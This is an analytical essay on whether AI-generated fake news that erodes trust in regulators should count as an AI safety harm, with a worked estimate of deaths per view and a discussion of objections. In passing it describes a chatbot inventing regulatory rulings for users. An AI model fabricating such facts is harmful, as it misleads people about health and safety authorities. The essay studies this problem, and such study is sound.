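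A control structure can weaken for years before anyone gets hurt. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had cleaned a pipe improperly. According to Leveson, a long series of decisions had already left the plant in a state where any small error could cause a disaster. Repeated false stories could weaken a medicines agency in a similar way, if trust did not recover between stories.

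*Unsafe at any AUC* lists STAMP's usefulness for AI systems as an open question and notes that any such model represents only part of a system. Drawing the control structure shows where lost trust could matter, but not how often people act on their distrust.

### Three routes to injury

Lost trust can lead to injury most directly by changing how the public behaves. People who distrust an agency may ignore its warnings, refuse products it has approved, or buy products it has banned. This effect matters most where protection is voluntary, as with vaccines, food recalls and advice to stop using a faulty appliance.

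Lost trust could also cause injury more slowly, through companies and politicians. A factory owner who expects the agency to lose its powers may take inspections less seriously. Legislators who believe that the agency hid deaths may cut its budget or hand its work to a weaker body. The public could then be less well protected, including people who never saw the false story. The beliefs of a few hundred politicians may therefore matter more here than those of millions of viewers. A US senator celebrated the forged resignation letter from the chair of the Federal Reserve, so a fake can reach such people, but no documented case links an AI fake to a change in a regulator's powers.

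False stories can also use up the regulator's time. In 2022, local election offices in the United States reported a flood of near-identical records requests after Mike Lindell, a businessman who promoted false claims about the 2020 election, urged his followers to file them. Staff had to answer them while preparing for the midterm elections. Similarly, if a safety regulator with 100 inspectors moved five of them to answering rumours, it could inspect roughly 5% fewer factories. The resulting injuries would depend on what the missed inspections would have found. Someone could make this worse by using generative AI to submit thousands of invented side-effect reports, since the agency might then miss a real danger among them.

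Researchers have studied the route through the public far more than the other two, so any estimate of the total harm leaves out damage through those two routes that could be larger than the damage it counts.

### What false claims do to vaccination

Randomised experiments give the clearest causal evidence, though they measure intentions. *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA* (2021), by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, reports an experiment from September 2020, before either country had approved a COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers showed false claims about the vaccines to 3,000 people in each country and accurate information to about 1,000 others. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false claims lowered that intention by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US, compared with the accurate information.

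The effect on a population also depends on how many people see the claims. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined experiments on 18,725 people with data on the vaccine stories that American Facebook users saw in early 2021. A single piece of misinformation lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. But stories fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of all views of vaccine stories. The researchers estimated that unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines lowered intentions 46 times as much in total, because far more people saw them. One of the most widely seen was a newspaper report about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination.

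Much of that unflagged material was accurate but misleading, and accurate stories fall outside the regulator case. So a safety team would not count the kind of content that did the most damage in 2021. AI could change the proportions by making false stories cheaper to produce and more convincing, but the Facebook data are too old to show whether it has.

Neither study measured trust in a medicines agency. The regulator case is about lost confidence in the agency, and a fake that puts people off one vaccine may do less lasting damage than one that makes them doubt all the agency's decisions. A team that only wants to prevent deaths has little need to separate distrust of a vaccine from distrust of the agency that approved it, since either can lead people to refuse the vaccine.

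### What lost trust does to behaviour and health

Some researchers have used sudden events to study people's behavior as well as their intentions. In 2012 a court in Rimini, Italy, accepted the false claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) had caused a child's autism. In *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news* (2019), Vincenzo Carrieri, Leonardo Madio and Francesco Principe compared regions with better and worse internet access. After the ruling, child vaccination fell where people had more exposure to online media, and uptake of other vaccines fell too.

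In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover while hunting for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban then spread propaganda against vaccines and vaccination workers. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) compared vaccination rates across districts and between children born before and after the news. Rates fell by 12% to 20% for each additional standard deviation of support for Islamist parties in a district. The propaganda was false, but it built on a real deception, which probably made it more persuasive than an invented scandal would have been.

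*Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), by Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker, traces the effects of lost trust furthest, to early deaths. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and left them untreated. After a newspaper exposed this, older Black men went to doctors less and died earlier. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the news cut life expectancy at age 45 among Black men by up to 1.5 years. The case shows that even reasonable distrust of a public health body can lead to early deaths. Because the story was true, the case cannot show what a false one would do.

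These three studies support causal conclusions, but less securely than a randomised experiment would. Each assumes that the groups it compares would have followed similar trends without the event. Another change at the same time, such as a local shortage of health workers, could have caused part of the difference.

Comparisons between whole countries are weaker evidence still. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, examined 177 countries and found lower infection rates where people had more trust in government and in one another. If the relationship were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have cut global infections by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%. But these estimates rest on correlations. Countries with more trust may also have better housing, more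 sick pay and less corruption, and a government that handles an epidemic well may earn trust by doing so. Trust in government is also much broader than trust in one agency.

The Philippines had a similar sequence of events, again without proof of cause. In late 2017 the manufacturer of a new dengue vaccine disclosed that the vaccine could make dengue worse in people who had never been infected, and a bitter political dispute followed. *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Heidi Larson and colleagues, 2019) found that the share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. A large measles epidemic followed in 2019. Vaccination was already falling before the scare, so nobody can attribute all of those measles cases to it.

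Together, the studies make it likely that a false story that destroyed trust in a good medicines agency would injure some people. They do not show this for AI-generated stories, and they deal almost entirely with vaccination. No comparable studies exist for trust in an aviation authority or an electoral commission.

### A worked estimate

A simple estimate for the route through the public multiplies five numbers:

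injuries = people exposed × fall in the share who trust the regulator × share of those who drop the protection × chance of injury without it × share of the effect due to AI

Suppose that 10 million people see an invented report that a medicines agency hid deaths from a vaccine. The share who trust the agency falls by half a percentage point, so 50,000 fewer people trust it. One in five of those 50,000 refuses the vaccine, leaving 10,000 unprotected. One in 1,000 of the unprotected suffers a serious injury from the disease, or ten people. If 30% of the story's effect would not have happened without AI, then AI accounts for three of the ten injuries.

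All of these values are invented. If trust instead falls by five percentage points and one unprotected person in 100 suffers an injury, the same calculation gives 300, because each change multiplies the result by ten. A team could choose whichever figure supports what it already thought about the regulator case, so it should replace the invented values wherever it can.

One million is a reasonable estimate of the number of people exposed to a successful fake. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found 22 AI-related items with at least that many views. Views overstate the number of people, since some watch more than once, but for an actual fake, the platform can count the people who saw it.

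No study has measured how far trust falls after an AI fake about a regulator, or what share of people then drop a protection. The vaccine experiments measure the two steps together, from seeing a false claim to losing the intention to get vaccinated. Allen, Watts and Rand estimate a drop of 0.015 per piece of misinformation, and Loomba and colleagues a drop of about 0.06. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, reviewed 47 experiments and found that behaviour changed a little over half as much as intention. Halving the two estimates gives a change in behaviour of about 0.0075 and 0.03.

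The chance of injury depends on the disease and the year. Katherine Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States*, estimated that vaccination would have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults between May 2021 and September 2022. There were roughly 60 million unvaccinated adults, so that is about four deaths per 1,000.

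No published value exists for the share of the damage due to AI. About a quarter of Full Fact's recent fact checks involved AI content, but that figure shows how common AI fakes are, not how much less damage the campaigner would have done without AI. The share is zero if he would have written the story himself and reached as many people, and it may be close to one if he could not have produced a convincing forgery. The estimate therefore still uses the invented value of 0.3.

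| Term | Invented low case | Invented high case | Using published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fall in the share who trust the regulator | 0.005 | 0.05 | No separate value |
| Share of those who drop the protection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0075 to 0.03 for this and the fall in trust together |
| Chance of injury without it | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.004 (deaths only, COVID-19) |
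| Share of the effect due to AI | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 (still invented) |
| Result | 3 injuries | 300 injuries | 9 to 36 deaths |

So one widely seen fake during a pandemic as dangerous as COVID-19 in 2021 might account for nine to 36 deaths, a serious harm by the standards of most industries. This estimate is probably too high, because experiments of this kind overstate the effect in daily life.

### Which number matters most

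Before an epidemic, the chance of injury is the largest source of uncertainty. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says that about one in five unvaccinated Americans who catch measles is hospitalised. Suppose only one unvaccinated child in 2,000 catches it during a quiet year. The chance of a hospital stay is then 0.0001, one-fortieth of the chance of death in the COVID-19 calculation. With the same number of viewers and the smaller effect on behaviour, the estimate falls from nine deaths to about 0.2 hospital stays. Even this estimate is too high, because most viewers do not have a child who is due for a vaccine.

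Once a particular disease is spreading, epidemiologists can estimate the chance of injury fairly well, and the platform can count the story's views. The main uncertainties are then the story's effect on trust and behaviour, and the share of that effect due to AI. If either is zero, so is the estimated injury. In Ognyanova and colleagues' study, people who visited fake news sites came to trust political institutions more, so the story could even increase trust. An experiment on trust in a named regulator would narrow the uncertainty about the story's effect, but the share due to AI would remain a matter of judgement.

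The calculation also leaves out three factors. An unvaccinated person can infect others, so the number of injuries may be several times larger in a fast-moving epidemic. But the people who believe the fake may be those who would have refused the vaccine anyway, in which case it has no effect. The effect also shrinks if trust recovers before the next appointment.

Leveson would probably object to estimating harm by multiplying a chain of numbers, which is close to the kind of model that STAMP replaces. *Unsafe at any AUC* reports her view that probability is unknowable. Her approach has engineers identify the conditions that must hold, such as patients receiving accurate warnings in time, and then look for every way the control structure could fail to maintain them. Habli is less strict and accepts the technical definition of risk, but he regards risk as a social construct shaped by uncertainties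 that are hard to quantify. He adds that likelihood is especially hard to assess for general-purpose models because their developers often avoid specifying a purpose or context.

Both concerns are good reasons not to quote "nine deaths" as a finding. But a funder that makes no estimate still has to choose between projects, and will rely on a guess nobody can examine. The calculation is more useful than STAMP for showing what would have to be true for the harm to be large, while STAMP is more useful to an engineer who already accepts that the hazard exists and wants to control it.

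### How experts rank the harm

A safety team also has to compare fake news about regulators with other AI risks. The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues is the broadest attempt to put such risks on one scale. The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards before 2030. False information scored 3.44. The concentration of power scored 3.47, and dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49.

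The gap between false information and the top of the list is therefore tiny. The risks differed more in the experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave false information a 12.8% chance (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%), compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate fell below 10% for false information but stayed above 10% for the other two.

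Three of the survey's categories bear on the regulator case. False information covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, like the chatbot's imaginary aviation ruling. Disinformation and influence covers the campaigner's forgeries, and loss of consensus reality covers a general loss of agreement about facts. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

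These results support the view that harm to public knowledge is among the major risks from AI. They cannot settle whether it is a safety harm, because the choice of scale had already decided that question. The survey's scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths and damage to democratic norms and human rights. On that scale, undermining democratic institutions can be as severe as killing up to 99 people. An engineer who counts only injuries would need a different scale, and the ranking might then be quite different.

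The experts' reasons also did not match the regulator case. One gave false information a high rating because of the cost of scams, although fraud had its own category. Another doubted that AI would add much harm, because people already believe so much misinformation from television and other familiar sources. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that disinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions overlap, although they put them in separate categories.

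The probabilities also warrant caution because experts rated only the areas they claimed to know, and people may see their own subject as unusually dangerous. Only 71 experts claimed expertise in false information. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did, and describe their own figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

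The worked estimate is rough, but with the COVID-19 values and the smaller effect on behaviour, AI accounts for about nine deaths per million views. A million deaths would then need about 110 billion views, or more than 13 for every person alive, even if every view had the full effect. Vaccine refusal after individual fake stories would therefore not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Experts who expect one from false information must have something else in mind, such as a deadlier disease, large financial losses or a collapse of institutions, all of which are possible.

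A ranking by severity also does not show where money would do the most good. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost. A funder might reasonably choose to address a smaller risk that is cheap to reduce, and helping a medicines agency publish corrections quickly may be much cheaper than preventing the misuse of a powerful model.

### Where to set a limit

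In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from AI would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed thresholds for companies and governments in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted the thresholds to cover more than weapons and cyberattacks, because a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse can hide gradual damage such as the deterioration of democratic norms.

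Misinformation is one of their three detailed examples, and setting a threshold for it proved harder than for weapons. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they could suggest a number. For example, a model poses an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points. For misinformation, they instead describe the threshold as outputs "causing immediate severe harms that can be further exacerbated by accelerated spread". Their example is false information about vaccines during a pandemic, which can harm the person who believes it and the people that person infects.

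Raman and colleagues give several reasons for the lack of a number. An error that is trivial in advice about house plants can be deadly in medical advice, so they recommend separate limits for each use. Misinformation from a model does little damage unless it spreads. They also say it is difficult to prove that a false statement caused a particular harm, and many of the harms, such as lost trust in the media, have no direct material effect. The abilities that produce misinformation also make a language model useful, so a high test score may not justify stopping the model's development.

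Raman and colleagues suggest combining evidence of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy with evidence of how far and fast its output is likely to spread and whether the damage is reversible. Confidence matters because a system that gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence is more dangerous than one that gives it with low confidence. A model with high uncertainty and a high estimated risk should not go into sensitive uses such as health care. This approach would help with a chatbot that misreports a medicines agency's decisions, but it would do little about the campaigner, who deliberately asked for forgeries. Raman and colleagues leave deliberate disinformation out of this example.

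The wording also excludes part of the regulator case. An invented claim that a vaccine kills people could meet the threshold during an epidemic. A series of false stories that slowly weakened trust in the same agency probably would not, because no single story would cause immediate severe harm. The threshold therefore covers the injury but may not cover the loss of trust that made it possible, even though Raman and colleagues want to include gradual damage.

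A laboratory could make the threshold more precise by combining it with an estimate of deaths per view. Saeri and colleagues' scale places harm in its second-highest category once deaths reach about 100. At nine deaths per million views, a fake vaccine story during a pandemic like COVID-19 would reach that level after about 11 million views. The figure would change with the disease and with better evidence about behaviour, but staff monitoring a model's misuse could use it to judge roughly when a false story about a regulator had become an emergency.

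## Answering the objections to a broad scope

A person can accept that a forged letter about a vaccine might kill people and still want AI safety to leave such cases to others. Critics of a broad scope argue that it gives the field too much to do, pulls it into party politics, endangers free speech and helps companies look safer than they are. These arguments are strongest against option 1, which counts lost trust as a harm in itself, but parts of them also apply to option 5, which counts the loss only as a cause of injury.

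### Too many harms for one word

The worry about overload draws on a pattern psychologists noticed in their own vocabulary. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) argued that words for harm, such as abuse, trauma and prejudice, had gradually broadened in meaning. In *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) illustrate this with bullying. In the 1970s researchers used the word for repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. The word then spread horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single unintended act.

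Haslam and colleagues expect a broader definition of harm to have mixed effects. It draws attention to suffering that people used to ignore, but it can also make severe harm seem trivial and restrict what people feel free to say. According to *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, the left tends to see this broadening as growing moral concern, while the right tends to see it as growing fragility.

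Fearnley and Habli apply the theory to AI, starting from the core harms of safety engineering. One example in their table, AI that spreads convincing fake news and undermines trust in democratic institutions, is very close to the regulator case. They class it as horizontal creep because lost trust is a different kind of thing from a broken arm, not a milder version of one. A chatbot that makes its user anxious is vertical creep in their sense.

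The same table lists loss of control to a superintelligent system as horizontal creep. So anyone who excludes fake news about regulators from AI safety only because it stretches the engineers' meaning of safety would have to exclude research on AI takeover too. Option 5 stretches that meaning less than either, because the harm is still an injury and only the chain of causes is longer.

Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in a wider meaning of "safety". Engineers who consider more kinds of harm learn how risks combine, which also helps people in AI ethics. And once "safety" can mean several things, a company has to state which harms its safety case covers and why it accepts the rest. The drawbacks include disputes within the field and unclear responsibility for particular harms. Fearnley and Habli decline to call the change progress or regress, warning that the word could become meaningless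 in practice if everything is a safety issue, and that a strictly traditional definition could miss serious harm.

John Tasioulas complained that the 2023 summit declaration stretched safety across almost every value. Crooked Timber's *On Public Reason & Inflated Concepts* (2023) quotes his earlier account of "conceptual overreach", in which a concept absorbs ideas foreign to it. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024) reports that he called the declaration's contents a "highly unstructured list of concerns". The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* shows that the declaration names privacy alongside human rights and fairness alongside ethics, although each pair overlaps. An official who has to turn such a list into rules cannot tell what to do when two items conflict.

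Tasioulas did not ask for a narrow scope, though. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), he hoped that the stretching was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive. His colleague Brent Mittelstadt complained on the same page that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. The two comments are compatible because Tasioulas was describing what the declaration mentioned and Mittelstadt what the summit concentrated on, and a government can easily combine a broad text with a narrow programme.

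Reed Albergotti, technology editor of Semafor, made the practical objection in March 2024. He asked readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. No single agency or profession could do all this, he argued, so no single term should cover every effect of AI. Two people who worry about extinction agreed with him about the terminology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, wanted different names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

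Alondra Nelson disputed the history behind this complaint. She told Semafor that academic researchers, followed by trust and safety teams at technology companies, had used a broad definition of AI safety from the start. In her view, the UK had tried to change the meaning in 2023 by announcing an institute for technical problems with future advanced AI, while Kamala Harris's speech kept the broad definition.

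Most accounts of the phrase's history contradict Nelson. Roytburg traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about existential risk. Lin and colleagues describe early concerns, from the mid-2000s, as mostly about hypothetical superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 agenda, then directed researchers towards accidents in machine learning. Nelson's case is stronger for the work than for the name, because people were studying biased and misleading systems well before 2023, but Semafor reports that many of them considered this a separate field. Her description of the UK's institute is also only partly right, since its early remit mentioned influence on democracy. The engineers' sense of safety is older than Yudkowsky's or Nelson's, and it originally covered neither extinction nor democracy. Even a settled history would not tell a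 funder which scope to use now.

In *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (2025), the philosopher Eve Kitsik offers a more useful way to think about the dispute. Kitsik doubts that wider words confuse people. Spanish speakers use the same word, *dedos*, for fingers and toes without mixing them up. A wider word does change where people direct their attention, including their money and time. It does this partly through emotion, because people react to a word like "harassment" before they have looked at the details, and partly through commitments. A university that has promised to act on sexual harassment has to act on whatever people come to call by that name.

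An AI laboratory that has promised to make its models safe is in a similar position. If false stories about regulators become a safety matter, its staff can insist that the promise covers them, and dealing with them would take effort away from other work. Kitsik also cites experiments suggesting that marginal examples of a harm make people take the harm less seriously. Those experiments were not about AI, but a minister who mostly hears "AI safety" applied to fake videos might be slower to react to a warning about a pathogen.

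The overload objection is mainly about budgets and skills, and it is strongest against a single team that has to cover everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would let all projects compete on merit, which requires someone who can judge them all. A funder can treat fake news about regulators as an AI safety problem, set aside a fixed share of its money for that work, and have people who study public trust assess the proposals.

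Albergotti's comparison also fits fake news about regulators less well than it fits his own examples, because OSHA is itself a regulator. Carbon emissions have little to do with OSHA's job, but a forged memo saying that it had hidden deaths from a chemical could lead workers to ignore its warnings about that chemical. Such a story would interfere with the protection from physical harm that Albergotti wants the agency to concentrate on.

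### Losing support by taking sides

Even a programme with enough money may have political reasons to avoid the subject. People campaign on claims that others call misinformation, whereas nobody campaigns for easier access to nerve agents. A programme that decides which claims are false will offend some of these campaigners, who may then also oppose its work on pathogens or loss of control. Someone who attended a White House advisory committee in 2024 told Semafor of a worry that AI safety would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI".

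The trouble began with disagreement over facts. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* points out that Americans are divided even over the inflation rate and who won the 2020 election. It also describes how Elon Musk has used "safety" to mean removing the guardrails that limit what an AI system will say. By then, supporters and opponents of those guardrails could both describe their policies as "safety".

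Research on misinformation had already come under political attack. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied online harms, including rumours about US elections and COVID-19. According to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024), Republicans alleged that its research amounted to censorship. Jackson (2024), in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, describes lawsuits and congressional subpoenas against it. By June 2024 its founding director and research director had left, and Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the eight-person group would do no more research on elections. Jim Jordan, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, welcomed the outcome as a win for free speech.

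The pressure then reached AI companies and government guidance. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reports that Jordan subpoenaed sixteen companies for five years of communications about restricting AI output. The companies included Adobe and Nvidia, which do not run platforms for public speech. In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended removing references to misinformation from the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide published by the US standards institute NIST. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation.

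This record shows that research on misinformation can lose its funding and staff, but not that a safety programme loses its other work by including the subject, since the Stanford group was never such a programme. Two events in 2026 suggest that Congress does not always divide along party lines. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July members of both parties backed a bill proposing audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models. That fits the view that a narrow scope attracts wider support. But MeriTalk's *House Members Press Big AI CEOs on Election Protection Steps* reports that in May a Republican and a Democrat wrote to the heads of seven AI companies about false election information. They asked how the companies corrected errors and whether outside auditors had checked their models' answers about candidates.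 The letter gave equal weight to political bias in either direction, which probably made it easier for both men to sign.

Those who favour a broad scope reply that a narrow one is also political. Fearnley and Habli call the scope of safety "inherently political" because it affects funding, expert advice and regulation. The Conversation adds that a summit built around "safety" risked presenting regulation as a set of technical problems for experts, with little say for the people affected. A narrow scope does not keep a programme out of controversy either. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, October 2026) reports that critics think the safety push is meant to sideline American companies that favour open-source models.

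The reply is sound, but two political choices can carry very different risks. Suppose a funder's programme does 100 units of good each year, and work on fake news about regulators would add five. Including that work is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing the whole programme by less than about five percentage points, since 105 units with a 95% chance of survival come to slightly less than 100. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a large programme with valuable work on pathogens has more reason to be careful than a small one. The funder could lower the risk by using a separate grant or host institution for the fake news work, while still treating the harm as a safety harm.

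The political risk also changes with elections. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs promise to investigate AI companies and how platforms handle elections. A laboratory that dropped misinformation from its scope in 2025 to avoid subpoenas could now be subpoenaed for dropping it. Matching the scope to whoever holds power would mean rewriting it every few years.

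A safety programme can avoid much of the dispute over truth by dealing only with fabrications. Records can usually settle whether a medicines agency wrote a particular letter, and people who despise the agency can accept the answer. Somebody independent has to check the letter, since an official might call a genuine leak a fake. Whether the agency "hid" deaths is harder to settle if it published the figures in an annex that few people read, because the answer depends on what counts as hiding. Covering only fabrications would exclude the misleading but accurate stories that did more damage to vaccination in 2021 than fabrications did, but a programme might reasonably tolerate that loss to get a rule that both parties can accept.

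### Free speech and deserved distrust

A more serious objection is that regulators sometimes deserve to lose people's trust. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators in the US House of Representatives criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for weak oversight and for relying on Boeing's own employees when certifying the aircraft. After the second crash, aviation authorities elsewhere grounded the 737 MAX while the FAA still defended it as airworthy. If a safety team counted every loss of trust in a regulator as harm, it would have to include passengers who rightly stopped trusting the FAA that week.

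Officials could also use the safety label against their critics. If a government classes loss of trust in regulators as a safety hazard, an embarrassed agency has a respectable reason to ask for a story's removal. Even Cecil (2023), who used to run an alliance of news organisations and platforms against disinformation, warns in *ChatGPT has opened a new front in the fake news wars* that regulation can suppress the truth. In Russia, she writes, the authorities often use the label of disinformation to stifle free speech.

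The word "censorship" can also be stretched. Kitsik observes that conservatives tend to accept wide uses of words like "censorship" and "silencing", while progressives want to keep them narrow. A university group that publishes a report on rumours does not delete anything, though a platform may delete posts because of it. But even if the word is sometimes stretched, a ministry with real power over publishers could still abuse the label.

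If people should trust only the trustworthy, as Onora O'Neill argues, the harm in the regulator case is better described as a loss of warranted trust through deception. The story must make people believe something false and, as a result, lose trust in a regulator that deserves it. "Deception" here has to include a chatbot's errors, because the traveller who is told about an aviation ruling that doesn't exist ends up with a false belief whether or not anyone meant to mislead her.

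This description excludes a great deal of speech. It does not cover a true report of a cover-up, even if an AI system wrote every word, or an argument that a medicines agency approves drugs too quickly or should not exist. It also does not cover a patient's account of a real side effect written with a text generator, because the patient has deceived nobody.

A false story about a regulator that really is failing is a harder test. Suppose an aviation authority lets manufacturers approve their own aircraft without proper checks, and someone uses AI to forge a bank statement showing its director taking a bribe. She took no bribe, but passengers believe the forgery and stop trusting the authority's approvals.

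Suppose that trust and trustworthiness both run from 0 to 100. The authority deserves 30, passengers trust it at 70, and the forgery lowers their trust to 50. This halves the gap between the trust it has and the trust it deserves, from 40 to 20. The failing authority has lost no warranted trust, and some passengers may be safer because they avoid its worst aircraft, so under the restated description this forgery is not the harm in the regulator case. If the authority had deserved 80, the same fall would have widened the gap from 10 to 30.

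That answer is right about the passengers' trust on that day, but it leaves out what may follow. If a journalist then exposes the bank statement as a fake, passengers may feel they have wronged the director, and their trust may rise to 75. That is 45 points above what the authority deserves, and a larger error than before the forgery. The authority can also answer the next genuine report about its inspections by reminding people of the fake statement. Nobody has measured such a rebound for a regulator. But in Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues' experiments, politicians gained support by falsely dismissing true written reports of scandals as misinformation. A real forgery would make such a false denial easier to believe.

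A failing regulator may still do some things well. The same authority might license pilots carefully, and passengers who have read about the bribe may stop believing its warnings about unqualified pilots too. Katherine Levine Einstein and David Glick similarly found that an accusation against a statistical agency lowered trust in unrelated institutions. The passengers' trust in the pilot licensing was warranted, so losing it does count as harm. A safety team therefore has to judge separately whether trust in each area of the regulator's work is warranted.

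The test also shows that the wording omits fakes that create unwarranted trust. If an AI-generated video falsely persuaded passengers that the authority's approvals were rigorous, they would lose no warranted trust, yet they might board a dangerous aircraft. An AI-generated video defending India's chief election commissioner has already appeared during protests against him. "Misplaced trust or distrust through deception" covers fakes in a regulator's favour as well as against it. The regulator case is still about eroded confidence, but a team that looked only for attacks on regulators would start to defend their reputations whether or not those reputations were deserved.

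The objection still leaves the problem of who decides how much trust a regulator deserves. Neither the regulator nor the minister who appointed its head can be the judge. Courts, auditors, foreign regulators and later evidence about the agency's decisions can help, but they may take years, and a safety team often has only hours. Where independent evidence is missing, the team can still say that a letter is forged without vouching for the agency. Classifying fake news as a safety harm does not by itself justify removing it, since engineers control many hazards with warnings or better information. Prominent public warnings about fakes also carry risk, because alarm about disinformation can itself lower confidence in democracy.

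### Making companies look safe

Supporters of broad and narrow scopes accuse each other of helping companies appear responsible, a practice often called safetywashing. The term is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how little it pollutes.

Critics of the narrow scope argue that a company can be called safe for preventing a few spectacular disasters while its ordinary products do harm. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, says safety in the everyday sense means that nothing unexpected or undesirable visibly happens. Software testing finds unexpected behaviour, and staff posing as attackers find weaknesses that hackers could use. But someone rejected by a hiring system for reasons linked to race or gender may never learn why, so she cannot complain. He fears that this shallow notion gives exploitative AI "a veneer of safety".

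His argument fits the chatbot in the regulator case well. When the chatbot invents a ruling by a medicines agency, the patient who receives it does not know that it is invented, so no complaint reaches the company. The model could pass every test of whether it helps people with weapons and still misinform them about the agency. The company could then truthfully call the model safe by its own definition, though most customers would understand the word differently.

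Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Felipe Thomaz, a professor of marketing at Oxford, described the 2023 summit and President Biden's executive order on AI as the result of successful lobbying by the largest AI companies, who feared small competitors. In his view, requiring government approval before release favours companies that already have data and political contacts. His criticism may be true of the rules without applying to the definition of AI safety, since a large company could also lobby for expensive rules about misinformation.

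The opposite objection is that a broad definition makes it easy to present ordinary improvements as safety work. Fearnley and Habli cite Richard Ren and colleagues, who use "safetywashing" for misrepresenting gains in a model's general abilities as advances in safety. If truthful answers about regulators count as safety, a company can claim to have improved safety just by releasing a more capable model, because that model will make fewer mistakes about everything, including medicines agencies. Yet the same model may write more convincing forgeries for the campaigner. A company could also move staff from neglected problems such as loss of control to filtering offensive images, and report that it employs as many safety researchers as before.

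Yudkowsky made a harsher accusation. He guessed that people who study bias scorn the risk of extinction and are trying to broaden any word attached to it to kill efforts to prevent extinction. There is no need to settle what they intend, because a broad label could take money away from work on extinction even if nobody wanted that.

Companies can do what both versions describe, and in both the company uses one general word where customers need several specific facts. A safety claim is much harder to inflate when the company names the harm. A doctor learns something from "this model misreports a medicines agency's decisions in 2% of test questions" that they would not learn from "this model is safe".

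Comparing a model's accuracy on regulators with its general accuracy would deal with the complaint by Ren and colleagues. Suppose a model answers 8% of general factual questions and 8% of questions about regulators wrongly. If its successor gets 4% wrong on both, the company has built a better model. If the successor gets 4% wrong in general but only 1% on regulators, the company has probably done something specific about the problem and can fairly call it safety work. Misuse by the campaigner needs a separate test of how often the model agrees to forge an agency's letter and how convincing the forgery is. A more capable model may well do worse on that test.

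These measures can expose safetywashing only if someone outside the company sees them. A company that chooses its own questions can pick easy ones, such as whether an agency exists, and avoid recent decisions, where invented answers do the most damage. It can do this under either a broad or a narrow definition.

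## Deciding whose job it is: where governments and laboratories draw the line

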